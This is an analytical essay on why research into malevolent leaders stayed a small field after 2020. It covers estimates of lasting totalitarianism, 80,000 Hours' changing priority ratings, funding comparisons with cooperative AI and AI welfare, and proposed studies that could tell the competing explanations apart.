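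Althaus has since become less discouraged by how many people already work on autocracy. He acknowledges that the area is more crowded than AI, but says AI is becoming more crowded too, and he doubts that useful work is harder to do on autocracy than on AI risk. He suggests policy careers, reporting on corruption in autocratic regimes, and financial reforms that make it harder for those regimes to launder money. He has also pointed funders to Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, and to the political scientist Lee Drutman, who argues for replacing America's two-party system with several parties.

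### How likely lasting tyranny is

The importance of this work depends on how likely a permanent tyranny is. Stephen Clare announced a new article on the subject in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The article's first version put the chance of permanent world rule at 1 in 30,000. After feedback, Clare raised the figure roughly a hundredfold, to about 1 in 330 over the next century. *Stable totalitarianism*, the version posted on the EA Forum in October 2024, also gives the higher figure.

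| Step | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10% chance that an AI system gives its controller a decisive edge | 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible |
| Intent | 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets it first, or that the first state to get it becomes totalitarian | 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it this way |
| Success | 1% | 5% |
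| All three | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The estimate for the second step changed the most, and the step's definition changed too. The first version required a totalitarian state. The revised one includes any leader or group that tries to make its rule permanent, such as the company heads and elected presidents whom researchers on AI-enabled coups worry about. Clare is very uncertain about all the estimates and keeps the last one low partly because other countries would resist.

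In response to the first version, Althaus gave his own figure of perhaps more than 1%, and he agreed that permanent control of the whole world was very unlikely. His figure is broader than Clare's in that it includes fanatical regimes that are not totalitarian and requires control of only part of the future, but stricter in that it also requires astronomical suffering there.

Partial control is easier because the regime does not have to defeat everyone else. North Korea has a tiny economy but survives, partly because its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. The fanaticism essay argues that future technology may favour defenders in the same way, and that AI surveillance could crush internal resistance. Outsiders may also not care enough to intervene. Althaus adds that autocracies sometimes cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did, though he accepts that Russia, China, Iran and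 North Korea are only loosely aligned today.

Althaus's rough starting point was that autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25% of the world's output and might keep a similar share of the future. That does not estimate the chance that they cause extreme suffering, and most autocracies are not fanatical. The fanaticism essay identifies only three clearly fanatical authoritarian regimes today, in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, which together produce about 0.5% of world output. Their dogmatism also slows their science and makes it harder for them to find allies. But the writers think that even 1% of the reachable universe would leave room for astronomical suffering.

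The revised figure narrows the gap between the estimates from about 300 times to about three. If Althaus's regime controlled a fifth of the future, a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 0.2% of the future, compared with 0.3% for a 0.3% chance of losing all of it. With the original figure of 1 in 30,000, the expected loss from partial control would have been about 60 times that from total control. Now the two are similar, though both estimates are guesses. Clare's article also gives some support to Althaus, since it describes the capture of one very powerful country as perhaps the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

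The economist Bryan Caplan has estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. The 80,000 Hours article also gives his estimates under other conditions, which bear on whether character or institutions matter more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change it much less, to 3% if parents chose freely and 10% if governments regulated the choice extensively. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that the number of countries could change the risk 250-fold, and that even a technology that worked directly on personality would help or harm depending on who controlled it.

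### Whether fanaticism replaces malevolence as the subject

Althaus and his co-writers treat fanaticism as an additional risk factor related to malevolence, and consider both important. They group the two mainly because both kinds of people may want others to suffer for its own sake, even after careful reflection. A selfish ruler could be bargained with, but a sadist or a believer in eternal punishment might refuse any deal. For the same reason, Althaus and his co-writers fear an AI that obeys a malevolent or fanatical owner more than many other misuses of AI.

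Securing AI models, preventing coups and protecting democracy would help against both malevolent people and fanatics. The proposals aimed mainly at fanaticism include using AI to improve public reasoning and designing institutions for a world with advanced AI so that fanatics can't capture them. Personality tests for leaders, central to the 2020 essay, play little part in this approach.

The newer essay widens the range of ideas in the original area, and its survey adds data about sadism. It may still have reduced the amount of work done in that area, because a long project on fanaticism takes time from one of the few people likely to write the next study of malevolent leaders.

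## Evidence for and against each explanation

Each of the four explanations for the field's small size implies a different response to the 2020 essay. More than six years have passed, which is long enough to compare these predictions with what funders, career advisers and the essay's writers did.

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People overlooked the problem | The work grows once people know about it and have money for it | Well-informed people with money leave it alone |
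| Little can be done about it | Interested people try, make little progress and leave | They leave without trying |
| Work on concentrated power already covers it | The same people move to work on concentrated power | They leave before that work exists, or go elsewhere |
| Personality is the wrong target | The same people move to work on ideology | They still treat character as important |

More than one explanation can be right, and a single career can fit several. For example, a researcher who fails to design a personality test and then takes a job studying coups would fit two.

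### Growth after 2020

The idea became known quickly. Althaus and Baumann posted their essay on 29 April 2020, and less than eight weeks later 80,000 Hours staff put the problem on a public list of possible top priorities. The essay has 352 points, a score based on readers' votes, and 96 comments on the EA Forum. The five later posts about malevolent people published there by October 2024 have 314 points and 30 comments in total. The older essay has had longer to gather votes, and the first essay on a subject often gets the most discussion, but there is no sign of growing interest.

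The amount of writing did increase for a while. Counting Hinchcliffe's short post, one dedicated piece appeared in 2020, none in 2021 or 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024. Buhler posted two short pieces on sadism in August and September 2025, which together take about 12 minutes to read. If they count as dedicated work, visible output continued for almost a year after *What is malevolence?*, but at a much smaller scale.

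The overlooked-problem view predicts more growth than this, but the test is imperfect. The view predicts growth only if the field gets money as well as attention, and visible spending was probably never more than about $135,000 a year. Someone who read the essay in 2020 and wanted a job in the field had no organisation to apply to. However, the CLR Fund made 37 grants after the essay appeared, and none of their titles mentions malevolent people.

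### How 80,000 Hours has rated the problem

80,000 Hours staff have given the problem a lower place over time.

| Date | Place given to malevolent actors |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | One of 17 "potential highest priorities" |
| 2022 | Still a "potential highest priority area" |
| June 2025 | Not mentioned in a major update of the list |
| January 2026 | Not among the nine headings on the main list |
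| May 2026 | "Sometimes recommended" on its own page, which is undated |
| July 2026 | Not among the core problems or emerging priorities in the site's menu |

The 2020 rating was only a tentative endorsement. Arden Koehler and other 80,000 Hours staff combined suggestions from six of their advisers with their own ideas, and treated two suggestions of the same problem as a reason to include it. They thought each problem might be as pressing as their top priorities, but had not investigated enough to know. In 2022, 80,000 Hours staff kept malevolent actors in this category and still thought the problem might turn out to be among the most important after more study.

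That study doesn't seem to have happened. The current 80,000 Hours page repeats most of the 2020 text, and staff label its depth "exploratory". They removed Mao from the examples of leaders with strong dark traits and added that malevolent leaders could harm people alive today. They wrote that they know of fewer high-impact opportunities than in their top areas, and that there has been "very little work". The lower rating is therefore weak evidence of how serious the problem is. A new set of labels may also explain part of the change.

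By July 2026, only four of the 17 problems on the 2020 list clearly appeared among the core problems or emerging priorities in the 80,000 Hours menu: great power conflict, space governance, s-risks and, in a new form, stable totalitarianism. The other 13 included malevolent actors, voting reform, surveillance and atomic-scale manufacturing. Since most of the 2020 problems stayed off the main list, this rough comparison suggests that malevolence's absence is weak evidence for any explanation specific to it.

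80,000 Hours' treatment of totalitarianism is more revealing. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), its staff said they had replaced their page on totalitarianism with one on AI-enabled power grabs, which they placed near the top of the list. They wanted to focus on the most severe and urgent scenarios, including those in which a small group gains dangerous control without a totalitarian state. By January 2026 power grabs were second on the main list, under the name "Extreme Power Concentration", according to Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026).

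This fits the view that work on concentrated power covers malevolence. But the June 2025 update includes the same doubt about power grabs, which might not be a big additional problem if people dealt well with the other issues on the list. Staff still ranked power grabs near the top, so overlap with other work doesn't seem to be enough to keep a problem off the main list.

Neglect doesn't explain the different rankings either, since 80,000 Hours staff in March 2026 called work on AI-enabled power grabs "a completely new field" with only a handful of people. The organisation's decision in April 2025 to concentrate on AI, after which it stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, also doesn't explain them. Malevolent control of AI was part of the case for work on malevolent people from the beginning, so if anything the decision should have helped that work. Staff cite a difference in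 the number of good opportunities.

### Why a shortage of opportunities is ambiguous

A shortage of opportunities fits all four explanations. If people overlooked the problem, nobody created the jobs, and a donor could fix this by funding some. If little can be done, jobs are scarce because there is little useful work to do, and new money would produce more essays but little protection.

The other two explanations imply that good opportunities exist under different names. A security engineer who stops an executive from tampering with an AI model reduces the influence of malevolent people, as does a lawyer who defends the independence of courts. But a career adviser would list the engineer's job under power concentration or information security and the lawyer's under democracy, so the malevolence page would look empty even if both jobs were excellent.

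The shortage of openings already existed in 2020, when 80,000 Hours staff warned readers that working on a less-explored problem could mean creating their own job, and that established areas offered better training. They saw this as a reason to look for self-motivated people, and their advisers guessed that 5 to 20% of the effective altruism community's resources should go to less-explored areas. So the lack of openings didn't prevent a high rating in 2020, though it is now the main stated reason for a lower one.

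The shortage would be more informative if staff had said what kind of opportunity was missing. If there were plenty of trained applicants but no funding for them, that would support the view that the problem is overlooked, whereas if there were money but no credible projects, that would support the view that little can be done.

### Cooperative AI and AI welfare

Macroscopic Ventures' record helps here because the funder supported other young subjects while knowing about malevolence. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, an older entry under the funder's previous name, it committed $15 million in May 2021 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid conflict. This was a year after Althaus and Baumann's essay. That September, the funder committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up a laboratory on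 the same subject under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

The two commitments total $18 million, about 27 to 250 times the estimated cost of all dedicated writing on malevolent people from 2020 to 2024. Ignorance can't explain the gap, since Althaus co-founded the funder.

The $15 million established the Cooperative AI Foundation, which planned to spend it on grants, scholarships, workshops and seminars, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. In 2026, five years after the first commitment, the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and a British government research agency in offering $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. Individual grants can be up to $1 million, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*.

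Macroscopic also moved into AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can have interests and how people should treat them. It has supported New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, which announced a $6 million endowment in May 2024, though other donors may have given some or most of that money.

| | Cooperative AI | AI welfare | Malevolent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic discipline | Game theory and the study of multi-agent systems | Philosophy of mind and research on animal minds | Personality psychology, which mostly asks other questions |
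| Research agenda | Detailed lists of open problems by 2020 | Questions taken partly from work on animals | Proposals in 2020 and a list of questions in 2024 |
| People to hire | Professors such as Conitzer, and their students | Philosophers and scientists at universities | Eight known writers and no laboratory |
| Problems that researchers can test | Whether AI agents cooperate in games and simulations | Few, because scientists have no agreed test of consciousness | Few, because powerful people can refuse tests and the results may take decades |

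Cooperative AI had the longest research history. The foundation's 2026 call traces its ideas to work by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1986, so the field had 35 years of research to build on when the $15 million arrived. A new grantee could read the open problems, run an experiment in a few weeks and publish it at a computer science conference. Someone who wanted to know whether callous people do more harm in high office would have needed years to find participants.

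AI welfare is the more useful comparison, because it also lacks good tests but still attracted funding. It had a university programme with academics who wanted to run it. Research on malevolent people has never had one, though psychology departments have many experts on dark traits. The older EA Forum entry lists game theory, decision theory, population ethics and peace studies among the fields the funder's grants cover, but not psychology. The comparison with AI welfare suggests that having someone to lead the work may matter more than having problems that are easy to test.

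Three subjects and one funder are too few to establish this. The funder may have preferred cooperative AI for other reasons, since CLR advised it on grants and was studying conflict between AI systems. Companies also have reasons to want AI agents that work well together, while few would want to pay for tests of their own executives. The funder may also have rejected other subjects that had a discipline, an agenda and willing academics, and a comparison of successes would miss them.

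A lack of funding may also explain why the subject lacks a research agenda and researchers. The Cooperative AI Foundation did not exist in its present form before the $15 million, and the Carnegie Mellon laboratory did not exist before the $3 million. A donor who endowed a research centre on malevolent leaders might have created both the agenda and the researchers. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that funders never noticed the problem, but it leaves open whether money would have worked.

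### Where the writers went next

Eight people have written work specifically about malevolent people. Their later work is the most direct test of the predictions about who would leave the topic and where they would go.

| Writer | Later work |
|---|---|
| David Althaus | Co-wrote the essay on ideological fanaticism and speaks for a large funder |
| Clare Harris | Analysed the survey for the fanaticism essay |
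| Tobias Baumann | Published a book on s-risks in October 2022 and helped to manage the CLR Fund |
| Chi Nguyen | Moved to other work, and managed some of the CLR Fund's grants |
| Jim Buhler | Wrote in July 2023 about whether future beings would care about suffering, then returned to sadism in 2025 |
| Jamie Harris, Kenneth Diao and Callum Hinchcliffe | No later dedicated work has come to light |

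Althaus and Clare Harris fit the prediction that people would move to ideology. Althaus explained his reason in a short forum post. Sadists may enjoy hurting people, but he was perhaps even more worried that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who could include most of humanity. He hoped to write more about this.

The timing suggests that Althaus took up fanaticism without giving up malevolence. In a comment that seems to date from mid-2024, he said he was already working on a post about fanatical ideologies, and *What is malevolence?* came out that October. In a later exchange about the new essay, he still treated character as important, arguing that barbarism often follows when countries abandon the core principles of liberal democracy, especially when fanatical or malevolent people are in charge.

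After the move, the researchers were also still concerned with individuals, but they widened the range of people they considered dangerous. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* focuses on the mindset and values of fanatics instead of on political systems, because fanatics can create and change those systems and could be dangerous under any form of government. This weakens the claim that the researchers came to regard the individual as the wrong target.

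The prediction that people would try the work and then leave has less support than it seems to. Most of the writers did leave, but none is known to have built or piloted a test of malevolence, so a failed test was not why they left. William McAuliffe is a better example because he lost hope in tests that are hard to fake, but he had not written dedicated work on the topic. Althaus also lost confidence in technological solutions, though none of his projects is known to have failed.

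The writers on malevolence have mostly not moved to working on concentrated power. Stefan Torges made the clearest move in that direction, going from CLR and Macroscopic to Forethought, but he did not write any of the dedicated work on malevolence. Some advice and money did go that way, since the fanaticism essay recommends preventing AI-enabled coups and Macroscopic funds related safeguards.

Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Davidson and colleagues published their report on AI-enabled coups in 2025, and little public money went to work on concentrated power before late that year. Almost none of the work that supposedly covers the subject existed in 2021 and 2022, yet nobody published dedicated work on malevolent people in those years. Coverage by other work could explain why the field has stayed small since 2025, but not why it barely grew before then.

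The subject seems to be merging with related ones. The EA Forum page on malevolent actors lists about 37 posts, but fewer than ten are mainly about malevolent people. Many of the rest are about terrorism, biological weapons or AI security. Forum users tag posts loosely, so this shows only that some of them see the topics as related.

The best evidence about money is that Althaus has a position at a funder. In a forum comment, apparently from 2025, he described what "we" planned to give, in figures that match Macroscopic's, and added that the total might rise above $100 million a year. The person who has done the most dedicated work on this topic can therefore propose grants for more of it to colleagues who share his concern, yet no such grant is visible.

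This is the strongest evidence in the record against the overlooked-problem view. It would be weaker if Macroscopic had made private grants, or if Althaus had little say over its decisions. It also doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because a funder would hold back if it thought the projects were weak, other grants protected people better, or work on fanaticism deserved the money more.

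### Tests that would separate the explanations

An open call for proposals on malevolent people would be the cheapest way to learn more. Reviewers could give one main reason for each rejection, such as an unreliable method, duplication of existing work or a poor choice of target, and publish the totals without naming applicants. Many strong proposals would suggest that people had overlooked the problem. If most proposals failed because their methods couldn't work, that would suggest that little can be done.

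A lack of applicants would be harder to interpret, because it could mean the problem is unattractive or the right people never saw the call. The organisers would need to advertise in psychology departments as well as on effective altruist websites. They would also need reviewers from more than one field, since a coup researcher might be too quick to call a proposal redundant.

The closest thing to such a call is Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. Longview expected to give most successful projects between $100,000 and $2 million a year, and also offered money to people who wanted to move into the field. Its 12 priority areas included secret loyalties, AI that follows the law, and autonomous weapons, but none was about leaders' character.

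Someone could have submitted a proposal on malevolent leaders, perhaps as basic research on the threat. But Longview was less likely to fund work outside its priority areas, and it excluded anything partisan or aimed at influencing elections, which might rule out a study of current candidates. Its ten examples of people it hoped to support included lawyers, economists, former military officers and journalists, but no psychologists. It also expected to give applicants little feedback, so even if it rejected every proposal about character, nobody outside would know why.

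A study of whether peer ratings predict abuses of power would test the claim that little can be done. Researchers would ask people early in their careers to rate their colleagues anonymously for callousness, deceit and cruelty, then wait to see how those who gained power behaved. They would also have to record participants' political beliefs. If beliefs predicted abuses of power and the ratings did not, the study would support the view that personality is the wrong target.

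The study would need to be large. If researchers followed 2,000 trainee officials and 5% reached senior posts, they would have 100 leaders to study. In that sample, a correlation between early ratings and later misconduct would have to be about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance. If only 2% of the leaders were malevolent, there would be just two, so the researchers would have to measure degrees of misconduct, using evidence such as staff complaints or court findings, instead of counting extreme cases such as dictators.

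Armies have had officer trainees rate one another since at least the Second World War. Researchers could compare surviving ratings with the trainees' later careers instead of waiting decades for new data. However, those ratings were mostly about leadership and may be of little use for measuring cruelty. No known published study has made such a comparison for dark traits. The German study of narcissism and promotion relied on self-ratings, and the subordinates who rated their leaders for psychopathy did so after the leaders had power.

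A cost comparison with coup prevention would test whether other work already covers the problem. A panel would estimate how much several real proposals of each kind would each reduce the chance that someone seizes power, or the chance that a malevolent person is the one who seizes it. The few dozen people who work on AI-enabled power concentration and the eight writers on malevolence all have some stake in the answer, so the panel should also include forecasters with a good record on other subjects.

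The panel would have to publish its results for several assumptions about how much worse a malevolent ruler would be. In the hypothetical comparison of general and targeted safeguards, how cheap targeted work had to be depended on that assumption. Two members could therefore agree about every project and still disagree about which kind to fund.

No such comparison is known. Longview's assessors consider cost-effectiveness when choosing between applications, but its call was not designed to attract proposals about character. The easiest way to begin would be for Longview or Macroscopic to have its own assessors score a few such proposals alongside those on coups.
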